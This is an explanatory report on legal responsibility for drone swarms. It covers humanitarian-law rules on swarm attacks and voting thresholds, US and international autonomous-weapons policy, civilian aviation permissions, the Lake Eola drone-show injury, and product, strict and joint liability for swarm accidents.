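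- how the law applies to autonomous weapons is unsettled;
- unpredictable software makes old disputes about responsibility worse;
- many people contribute, from coders to commanders;
- a commander may be unable to foresee what the system will do when committing to its use.

Oktenli treats only the last as partly an engineering problem and the others as governance problems. For swarms, the second also seems to be an engineering problem, because designers can choose a more predictable voting rule.

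### Each drone, each strike or the whole attack?

Distinction, proportionality and precaution make up much of the law on attacks. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers anticipate. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify targets, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

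Additional Protocol I defines attacks simply as acts of violence against the adversary, so a swarm's mission could be one attack or many. To apply the rule of distinction, it makes most sense to look at each target separately. If a swarm destroys nine radars and a civilian lorry, the strikes on the radars don't make the strike on the lorry lawful, and it doesn't matter how many drones hit the lorry.

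Proportionality often has to be judged over the whole attack. When they joined the protocol, Britain, Germany and several other states declared that they would assess military advantage this way, not from isolated parts of the attack. This can make a swarm attack harder to justify as well as easier.

Suppose ten drones attack a radar next to a house. Each has a 50 percent chance of getting through the air defences, any hit destroys the radar, and each drone that gets through is expected to injure one more person in the house. Judged on its own, each drone has an even chance of destroying the radar and is expected to cause half an injury. But when the other nine are counted, the tenth raises the chance of success only from 99.8 to 99.9 percent, and still adds half an expected injury. If all ten fly on regardless, the expected total is five injuries. If they arrive one at a time and the rest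 turn away after the first hit, the expected total is about one, with the same chance of destroying the radar, so a commander who could arrange this would have trouble defending an attack in which all ten fly on.

Additional Protocol I forbids treating clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. So a commander who sends a swarm at five workshops scattered among apartment blocks cannot justify the damage to the whole district by the combined value of the workshops.

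Precautions apply to the whole mission and to each strike. Planners have to choose the number of drones and the voting rule in advance, but they also need a way to stop a strike that has become unlawful. If jamming is likely to block a recall order, they have to compensate before launch, for example by choosing a smaller area or a shorter mission.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli conclude that controlling each robot directly is impossible and counterproductive, so human involvement has to shift to the swarm as a whole. They also found no general method for explaining how individual rules produce group behaviour. A commander who has to estimate civilian harm therefore needs test results for the group, because nobody can reliably predict its behaviour from the rule one drone follows. Still, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reject the idea that interaction between machines inevitably ends human control.

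### Three composition rules

Oktenli compares three composition rules, which differ in where investigators can find a human decision:

| Composition rule | Where a person decides | What evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Every member must confirm | At each confirmation, if a person gives it; otherwise when someone sets the drones' targeting thresholds | A confirmation from each drone |
| Enough members must succeed | In planning, when someone chooses the targets, the number of drones and the acceptable losses | The plan and the tracks of all the drones, including those that failed |
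| One leads and the rest follow | When someone sets the leader's parameters and how followers respond | The leader's log and the orders the followers received |

Oktenli considers the first rule the easiest to trace because the human confirmations are explicit and recorded. Oktenli also says that small Ukrainian drone teams followed something close to this rule early in the war. But a drone's targeting threshold can be met without human confirmation. Ten drones with the same recognition software could produce ten confirmations of the same mistake without anyone having looked at the target. The relevant human decision would then be the choice of threshold.

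Under the second rule, planners accept losses and send extra drones. If they need four drones to arrive and expect half to get through, sending ten gives them about an 83 percent chance of success. On average, five drones don't arrive, and a report that the mission succeeded would not show where they came down, which may matter most to civilians. Oktenli writes that under this rule no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation respected the law. That is true of the operation as a whole, but one drone diving into a house may be enough to show that something went wrong.

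The radar swarm's quorum doesn't exactly fit either rule. The quorum is the number of drones that must agree before an attack, whereas the second rule concerns the number that succeed in the attack. Investigators of the lorry strike would need every drone's votes and the count each drone made from the messages it received. They would also have to find out who decided to leave out the identity numbers.

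Under the third rule, investigators can easily find the decisive machine but may struggle to find a responsible person, since whoever set the leader's parameters may not have foreseen what the followers would do. If the enemy shoots down the leader and another drone takes over automatically, investigators also need to know who wrote the rule for choosing a new leader.

### Does the composition rule belong in a weapons review?

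Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Oktenli argues that choosing a composition rule is "a legal decision as much as an engineering one" and should be part of this review. Before the swarm flies, a reviewer should be able to say where a human exercises judgement in each mode of operation.

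A simple calculation supports this. Suppose, as in the unarmed search, that each of ten drones has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a particular lorry for a radar:

| The swarm attacks if | Chance of a wrong attack, independent errors | Chance if all ten always make the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any one drone says yes | 65 percent | 10 percent |
| At least six say yes | About 1 in 6,800 | 10 percent |
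| All ten say yes | 1 in 10 billion | 10 percent |

The aircraft and the recognition software are the same in every row. A lawyer who reviewed only one drone would know its 10 percent error rate, but not whether the swarm was far safer or far more dangerous than that rate suggests. The lawyer also needs to know how often the drones make the same mistake.

The UN experts' draft (GGE on LAWS) likewise says states should review modifications that significantly change how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. Lowering the threshold from six votes to one would surely qualify, even though it might mean changing a single number.

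The review cannot settle everything, because the reviewer does not know where a commander will use the swarm. A voting rule that is acceptable against warships on the open sea may be unacceptable in a town. A sensible review would therefore approve a range of settings for particular surroundings. If commanders can choose the voting threshold on the day of an attack, their duty to take precautions also covers that choice.

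Article 36 also leaves each state to judge its own weapons, usually in secret, and sets no procedure for doing so. Even if the review is poor, someone still chooses to launch the swarm, and a court can ask what that person knew about it. Oktenli says that a commander can't go back and find a decision that the design never required. That may be true of decisions during the flight.

### What US policy requires

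The United States has signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it. Its military reviews weapons under its own policy. The main document for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive requires legal reviews. It also requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike.

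The directive does not use the word "swarm", but it requires tests to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", a requirement that fits swarms well. Testers cannot list such behaviour in advance, but they can search for it by varying the number of drones, the weather and the faults. The directive does not say how many drones they must fly or how much unexpected behaviour is acceptable.

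Other duties depend on whether a weapon counts as autonomous, which means that once activated it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If an operator orders a swarm to attack a particular column of tanks, and the drones divide the tanks among themselves by auction, the swarm could count as semi-autonomous, because the column is a specific group of targets. If the order is to attack any tank of a certain model in the valley, the swarm is autonomous, because a type of tank is not a specific group.

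Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement in urgent cases. The system must also finish its attacks within the intended time and area. If it can't, it must break off or get input from an operator.

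Under the directive, a substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can require a new senior review, but the list doesn't include the number of drones. An army that went from ten drones to twenty might avoid a second review, although the directive separately requires monitoring to identify design changes that need more tests. Group size can change a swarm's behaviour, so adding it to the list would be an easy improvement.

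The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so a swarm of unarmed scouts might fall outside it even if their votes determined what a missile hit, unless officials treated the scouts and the missile as one weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* favours treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

Some of these provisions may already have changed. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the memorandum, concerned that a rapid update could shorten testing or reduce human judgement over the use of force. Annual reviews could help keep the rules current as swarms develop, but shorter testing would leave less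 time to find the group behaviour that the directive requires testers to analyse.

### From the 2019 principles to the Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under these, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to machines, and the weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command. Oktenli describes human responsibility as a goal rather than a way to reach it. The principles don't specify, for example, what a commander has to know about a swarm.

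In its December 2025 draft, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems provisionally agreed to prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. An army that had never tested twenty drones together would find it hard to show that it could anticipate what they would do. Under the draft, states should also restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself.

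A limit on the number of attacks is harder for a swarm to obey than for one machine. Suppose a commander allows four attacks, and the drones keep a shared count. If the swarm splits into two groups that lose contact, each group may carry out four attacks, for a total of eight. The commander could instead permit only four drones to attack, once each. This would cap the total at four without any communication, but the swarm would lose an attack whenever one of those drones crashed before attacking.

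The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a UN meeting. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft or something stronger, and singled out its paragraph on human control and judgement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the adopted version as heavily watered down.

In November, the convention's 128 member states met in Geneva and gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding (JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). According to Løvold, the text on the last night still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate",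 and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The main positions were:

- The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.
- Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.
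- Turkey had told the experts in September, according to a UN transcript, that their references to human control created no new legal standards and that their work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

China, by contrast, supported restrictions on fully autonomous weapons in a 2018 position paper but defined such weapons very narrowly. One requirement was that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts, so a swarm with a working recall order would fall outside the definition.

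Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward. Campaigners called it watered down, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The decision gives the experts a concrete task, but any one state can still block a binding text in 2028 under the consensus rule.

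### Is existing law enough?

States that oppose a new treaty have a reasonable starting point, because humanitarian law already applies to new weapons it doesn't name. It forbids indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cannot be used lawfully, so a state that sent an untested swarm into a city would already be in breach. Oktenli also thinks the law doesn't need to be rewritten, only applied earlier, when engineers choose how the swarm makes decisions.

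Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much open. SIPRI's *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* notes that it is still partly unclear or disputed how these rules apply to autonomous weapons. Two armies could both claim to have taken every feasible precaution, even if one had tested its swarm at full size a thousand times and the other had flown only a single drone. A treaty could require armies to test with as many drones as they intend to launch. Investigators could then check whether an army had done so, instead of arguing about what was feasible.

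The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants binding rules. In August, ICRC (2026) accepted that the experts' draft fulfilled their mandate but said a binding instrument would need several more elements.

The case for more specific rules is persuasive, mainly because a swarm's behaviour depends on facts that general principles don't cover, such as the number of drones and how their votes are counted. But better rules on testing would not change the mental element of war crimes. If an army met every requirement and its swarm still destroyed the lorry, there might be nobody to convict, the state might not have broken the law, and the farm workers' families might have no legal claim to compensation.

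### War torts

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon could do something that looks like a war crime, such as destroying a village, without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposes that the state that used the weapon should then be liable for a "war tort". A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, whether or not it is also a crime, and a war tort is a serious violation of humanitarian law for which nobody has to be criminally guilty.

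This would help if the attack on the lorry was a violation but no officer had the intent required for a crime. It might not help if the army had taken every feasible precaution, since there might then be no violation. In a second article, *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts of war. The families would then have to prove only that the state's swarm destroyed the lorry, not which drone miscounted or how much each engineer had contributed.

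The 1972 Space Liability Convention is a precedent for holding states liable without fault. It requires a state that launches a satellite to pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, however careful the state was. After the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million Canadian dollars without admitting liability.

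Such claims are harder to settle in war because both sides may have similar drones over the same road, and each can blame the other. A state might also object to paying if the enemy had used false satellite signals to misdirect its swarm, although a fund could compensate the families first and let the states dispute who should pay afterward. States that would not accept the word "negotiate" in Geneva are unlikely to accept automatic liability soon.

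Liability without fault would give armed forces a financial reason to test swarms at full size, since they would have to pay for unexpected harm as well as harm caused by carelessness. But if the payments were small, a rich state might find it cheaper to compensate the families of people its swarms killed than to spend another year finding out why the swarms attacked them.

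## Who must approve a civilian swarm, and who pays when it causes harm?

Civilian operators need an aviation authority's permission to fly a swarm. The United States and the European Union both have rules for one person supervising several drones, but those rules mostly suit drones that fly separately. Neither system has a standard test of how a group behaves.

### One pilot and many drones in the United States

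Most small commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107, a set of Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules from 2016. Each flight has a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for it and must be able to direct the aircraft. Part 107 forbids anyone from flying more than one drone at a time, so a swarm operator needs a waiver. The applicant must show that the flight would be safe under the waiver's conditions. The rules don't specify what evidence would show this for a group, so whether anyone compares twenty drones with ten depends on the application and the FAA's questions.

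A public fire service can also fly its drones as government aircraft, under an FAA certificate instead of a Part 107 waiver. The service then largely decides for itself whether its drones and pilots are fit to fly.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a new set of rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight (FAA (2025), *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*). The final rule was due by 7 December 2026, but four days earlier the White House's regulatory office was still reviewing it (Ryan (2026), *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA had not made the text public when it sent the rule for review in July (Harrison (2026), *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so the final rule may differ from the proposal.

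The proposal has no remote pilot in command. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) explains that the pilot's responsibility would shift to the company, which would have to name an operations supervisor to answer for overall safety. Flight coordinators would direct the drones, and a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than one person can manage safely, including in an emergency. A parcel-delivery permit would cover up to 100 aircraft. Companies with larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight.

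A supervisor with authority over training and procedures is better placed to ask about untested group sizes than a pilot at the launch site. But the limits concern workload and fleet size, not how the drones react to one another. The proposal also relies on strategic deconfliction, which means planning flights in advance so that they don't conflict. Drones that choose their routes in the air have no detailed routes to compare before takeoff, although an operator could reserve an area for the whole group.

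The proposal would also change who gives way. Under Part 107, drones must yield to all other aircraft. Under Part 108, as Ryan describes it, some crewed aircraft that did not broadcast their position electronically would have to yield to drones. Exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving a heliport. In the invented helicopter case, the fire service's drones would have to yield to a rescue helicopter that was broadcasting. If the helicopter's transmitter had failed, its pilot might have to avoid twenty scattered drones, unless an exception applied. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026.

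### Permission in Europe

The EU sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. Low-risk flights within the pilot's sight fall into the "open" category and need no prior permission. The riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, fall into the "certified" category. A company searching a forest with twenty drones beyond its pilot's sight would be in the "specific" category and normally need an authorisation from its national aviation authority. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes much of the guidance these authorities use.

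EU law defines a remote pilot as someone who flies the drone by hand or, if it flies automatically, monitors its course and can change it at any time. This definition hardly fits someone who gives a swarm a goal and cannot be sure that a recall order will reach every drone. If the pilot cannot intervene, the flight counts as autonomous, and the operator, usually a company or public body, must assign the pilot's tasks to someone.

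For most flights in the specific category, the operator carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. In simplified form:

1. The operator estimates the risk to people below from the drone's size and speed and the number of people in the area.
2. It estimates how likely the drone is to meet crewed aircraft.
3. The two results give a level from I to VI.
4. The level determines how much evidence the operator needs about matters such as training, maintenance and the drone's design.
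5. The operator also shows what would keep the drone from straying into neighbouring areas.

The last step might have revealed the missing boundary in the helicopter case. But SORA's basic calculation covers only one drone, and a crash somewhere in a group of twenty is about twenty times as likely. SORA version 2.0 also left collisions between drones to later revisions. A good SORA score does not show that twenty drones will stay together, though an authority can ask for more evidence about the group.

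A public fire service might not need any of this, because the EU's basic aviation law doesn't cover firefighting or search and rescue done on behalf of the state unless the country chooses to apply it. If the country doesn't, the service has to show whatever national rules require.

### Five hundred drones over Lake Eola

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements launched a holiday show in Orlando, Florida, with 500 drones of about a kilogram each, under Part 107 and an FAA waiver. About five drones did not accept their launch data at first, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, restarted the fleet and removed two drones that still weren't ready.

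The drones rose in uneven layers. Some collided as they moved into their first picture, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He had open-heart surgery the next day, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida mom of boy hurt in Lake Eola drone show mishap* (2025). The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show, judging this safer for the audience than pausing the show and recovering the drones in mid-air.

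The board published its final findings in September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), someone had entered the centre of the show about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which moved the show about 18 metres closer to the audience. A 7-degree turn moves a point 150 metres from the pivot by about that much, so a small error in one setting used up a large part of the safety distance.

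The pilot's laptop also had an outdated geofence buffer of 5 metres instead of the company's new standard of 1 metre, which further reduced the safety area, according to the preliminary report. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. The board named the pilot's failure to place the centre over the launch site as the probable cause. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the settings. The company has since required such a check before launch, along with more set-up time and training.

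Investigators could compare every important setting with a correct value because the show had a central plan. Five drones probably sank in the lake, but the plan still showed the paths they should have flown. Losing logs would hinder an investigation more in a decentralised swarm, since no file would contain the drones' intended paths.

A central plan does not settle who has to pay. The boy's mother sued the city, Sky Elements, the American and South Korean drone makers named UVify, and the Latvian software firm SPH Engineering, accusing them all of negligence (News 6 (2025)). She alleges that the city should have vetted the operator better and that Sky Elements relied on one pilot for 500 drones (DroneDJ (2025)). She also alleges that the drones lacked reliable geofencing and emergency shut-off, and that the software had inadequate controls. Cherika Sukhnandan's *Verified Complaint* (2025)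 over a Macy's drone show in New York lists twelve named defendants and up to ten unidentified drone operators.

Federal law bars the Orlando family's lawyers from using the safety board's finding of probable cause in a damages suit, although they can use the investigators' factual reports as evidence. Florida also largely abolished joint liability for negligence in 2006, so each defendant normally pays only the percentage of fault that the jury assigns to it. If the jury assigned 60 percent of the fault to a company that could not pay, the family would lose most of that share of the damages.

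### When does an operator have to pay?

In most US states, someone hurt by a drone has to prove that the operator was careless. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for this in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

cost of the precaution < chance of the accident × size of the loss

Suppose testing twenty drones together would cost the maker 100,000 dollars, and skipping the tests leaves a 2 percent chance of a 20-million-dollar accident. The expected loss is 400,000 dollars, more than the tests would cost, so skipping them is careless. Courts don't usually make this calculation to decide cases, but it shows why skipping a cheap precaution is hard to excuse. The comparison is less useful against the operator, who may have had no reason to see the risk.

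Breaking an aviation rule makes a negligence claim easier to prove, but permission to fly does not usually protect a careless operator. The authority that gave the permission is difficult to sue in the United States. In the *Varig Airlines* case of 1984, the Supreme Court held that the FAA was immune from claims over its decision to check aircraft designs only by sampling.

Some countries make the operator or owner pay for harm without proof of carelessness. In Britain, the owner of an aircraft is generally liable for injury or damage it causes on the ground. German law covers people and property outside the aircraft, whether on the ground or in the air. For aircraft under 500 kilograms, Germany caps this liability at 750,000 special drawing rights (an international accounting unit), or roughly 900,000 euros. An injured person can claim more by proving fault.

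Strict liability for the operator, like Crootof's war torts, means victims don't have to explain the swarm's behaviour. It is also fairly easy to justify, since the operator chose to fly, benefits from the flight and can insure against the risk. It gives the maker less reason to test the drones, unless operators or their insurers can recover the damages from the maker.

### The new European rules for defective products

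EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces the product liability rules of 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Drones that a fire service bought and received before then stay under the old rules, although substantially modifying them later could bring them under the new ones.

A claimant still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several changes matter for swarms:

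- **Software is a product**, whether it comes inside a drone or separately. Free open-source software that people develop outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a drone is liable if it makes the drone defective.
- **Updates count.** A maker that still controls the software can be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply one that safety required. It can't escape by showing that the drone was safe on the day of sale.
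- **Other products count too.** When judges decide whether a drone is defective, they must consider how other products that people can be expected to use with it might foreseeably affect it. They must also consider any ability to go on learning.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and flight logs. The court must presume that the drone was defective if the maker refuses, or if the drone did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm. The second presumption will seldom help with a swarm, because hardly any mandatory requirements cover group behaviour.

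A further presumption looks more useful. If the technology is so complex that a claimant would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, the claimant need only show that it was likely. The maker can then try to prove the opposite. The pilot of the rescue helicopter would need evidence that the swarm was probably defective, such as simulations in which groups of twenty drones broke up, but would not have to explain every drone's turn.

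Makers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Published research on group size would weaken that argument in the helicopter case, but the argument might work for a hidden fault of an entirely new kind. Countries may exclude this defence, and Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive.

When several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the firms then divide the cost under national law. A drone maker and the supplier of a defective flight program could both be liable in this way. If a third party, such as the operator, contributed to the accident, that doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim.

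An EU directive works through national law, and each member state had until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary legislation. Germany chose to replace its Product Liability Act, and its cabinet approved the bill in December 2025. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. But national judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for the delay.

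The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's negligence had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. National law therefore still governs negligence claims against operators. The proposal might not have helped in the helicopter case, since a short, handwritten flocking rule might not count as AI.

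### Who pays in the helicopter case?

The original detour hurt nobody, so there may be nothing to compensate, although an aviation authority could still penalise a breach of the rules. Suppose instead that the pilot turns so sharply that the helicopter hits a power line. The pilot is injured, the helicopter is wrecked, and the wreckage damages a family's house. The new directive covers the drones, and the accident happens in Germany.

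| Loss | Claim against the maker under the directive | Strict claim against the drones' operator |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's injuries | Yes, if the drones were defective | Probably |
| The family's house | Yes, if the drones were defective | Probably |
| The rescue company's helicopter | No | Probably |

The directive compensates only natural persons and excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the rescue company would have to rely on other law. The claims against the operator are only probable because no drone touched the helicopter, so a court would have to accept that the drones' flight caused the accident.

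The case for a defect is strong. The drones had no hard boundary, their launch software accepted twenty drones although the maker had tested only ten, and the manual gave no warning. An American court would consider much the same facts under defective design and failure to warn. In many states, the claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as a cap on the number of drones, which would cost little to add.

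If a technician at the fire service altered the alignment gain, the service could count as the drones' manufacturer under the directive, provided that the change was substantial, the maker had not authorised it, and the service then put the altered drones into use. Without such a change, the service, as operator, might not be at fault, but under German law it could still have to pay the pilot and then try to recover the money from the maker.

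### Two operators, one accident

Now suppose the fire service launches only ten drones. A power company is flying ten of its own nearby to inspect its lines, and neither operator knows about the other. Both groups come from the same maker, whose manual now sets a limit of ten. Each drone treats as a neighbour any drone that broadcasts its position. When the groups meet, they behave like a flock of twenty and lose their common heading, and the helicopter crashes.

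It is easy to prove that both groups helped cause this accident, because it would not have happened if either had been absent. Fault is much harder to prove, since each operator obeyed the limit. A claim against the maker is more likely to succeed. The maker could have foreseen that two customers might fly near each other, and it could have made its drones ignore drones outside their own group except to avoid collisions.

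If the drones come from two makers, each could say that its drones worked perfectly until the other's arrived. Both makers' rules might be safe on their own and fail only in combination, like two incompatible software versions. The directive's reference to other products may help the pilot, but it covers only products that people can be expected to use together. The pilot could argue that this includes all drones that respond to each other's broadcasts. The makers would reply that two strangers who happen to fly in the same valley aren't using their drones together. No court has had to decide this yet. The pilot might also argue that people are entitled to expect drones to pass each other safely, whoever made them.

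Under the Rome Convention of 1952, if two aircraft collide or interfere with each other in flight and cause damage on the ground, both count as having caused it and both operators are liable. The convention applies only to damage by foreign aircraft, and the United States, Britain and Germany never joined it. It would not cover the pilot, who was in the air. But the principle of holding both operators liable could work for swarms, because it does not require anyone to decide which group disturbed the other.

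### Joint liability, a shared fund or a register?

A country could adopt that principle for drones and make all the operators involved **jointly liable** without proof of fault. If a court awarded the pilot 2 million euros, the pilot could collect it all from the fire service, which would then have to recover a share from the power company. The pilot would not have to wait while experts argued over how much of the harm each operator caused. Operators would also have a reason to find out who else was flying nearby.

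The objection to joint liability is that a small operator could have to pay for a large one's mistakes. Someone with two drones in a swarm of a hundred might owe the whole sum if the other operators were bankrupt. A law could limit this by exempting operators whose drones made no difference to the harm, or by capping what each pays beyond its own share. Either change would bring back some of the disputes that joint liability is meant to avoid, or leave the victim with part of the loss.

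Insurance makes joint liability easier to bear. EU law requires many drone operators to insure against harm to others. For a small aircraft, the minimum cover is 750,000 special drawing rights per accident, less than half of the pilot's 2 million euros. Part 107 does not require liability insurance.

An **insurance pool** would collect money from every swarm operator and pay victims even if nobody could identify the drones responsible. European countries already have funds for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. American nuclear operators must all contribute if an accident at one reactor costs more than that reactor's insurance covers. If swarms flew 200,000 drone-hours a year and caused one 2-million-euro accident every two years, the pool would need 5 euros per drone-hour, plus its running costs. For an hour's search with twenty drones, the fire service would pay the pool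 100 euros, plus a share of those running costs.

A flat fee would make careful operators subsidise careless ones, so the pool should charge more for untested group sizes or for flights among other operators' drones. It would have few accidents to base those charges on, and a year of high claims could empty a new fund. The pool would also need the right to recover money from a careless maker or operator, or its members would have less reason to be careful.

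**Compulsory registration of swarm software** could prevent some accidents and help explain others. The EU already registers most drone operators, and the United States registers most drones. Many drones also broadcast an identity, but the broadcast does not include the local rule each drone follows. A register could list each software version, the group sizes its maker has tested, and the other versions it can safely fly with. Launch software could then block a launch near an incompatible group, if it could detect that group in time.

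Makers would object that registration exposes trade secrets and slows urgent repairs. They could keep the code private and register only its version and test results, with a faster route for safety updates. The amount of testing is a bigger problem, because 50 registered versions would make 1,225 pairs to test, and covering different numbers of drones and weather conditions would take more tests. A common rule for passing unfamiliar swarms would need far fewer. Pilots already follow a rule like this when they meet head-on, and both turn right without knowing what the other is flying.

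Joint liability with compulsory insurance looks like the best starting point, because the pilot could be compensated without a new fund or a complete set of compatibility tests. Insurers would then have a financial reason to ask which software a customer uses and how many drones the software's maker has tested together.
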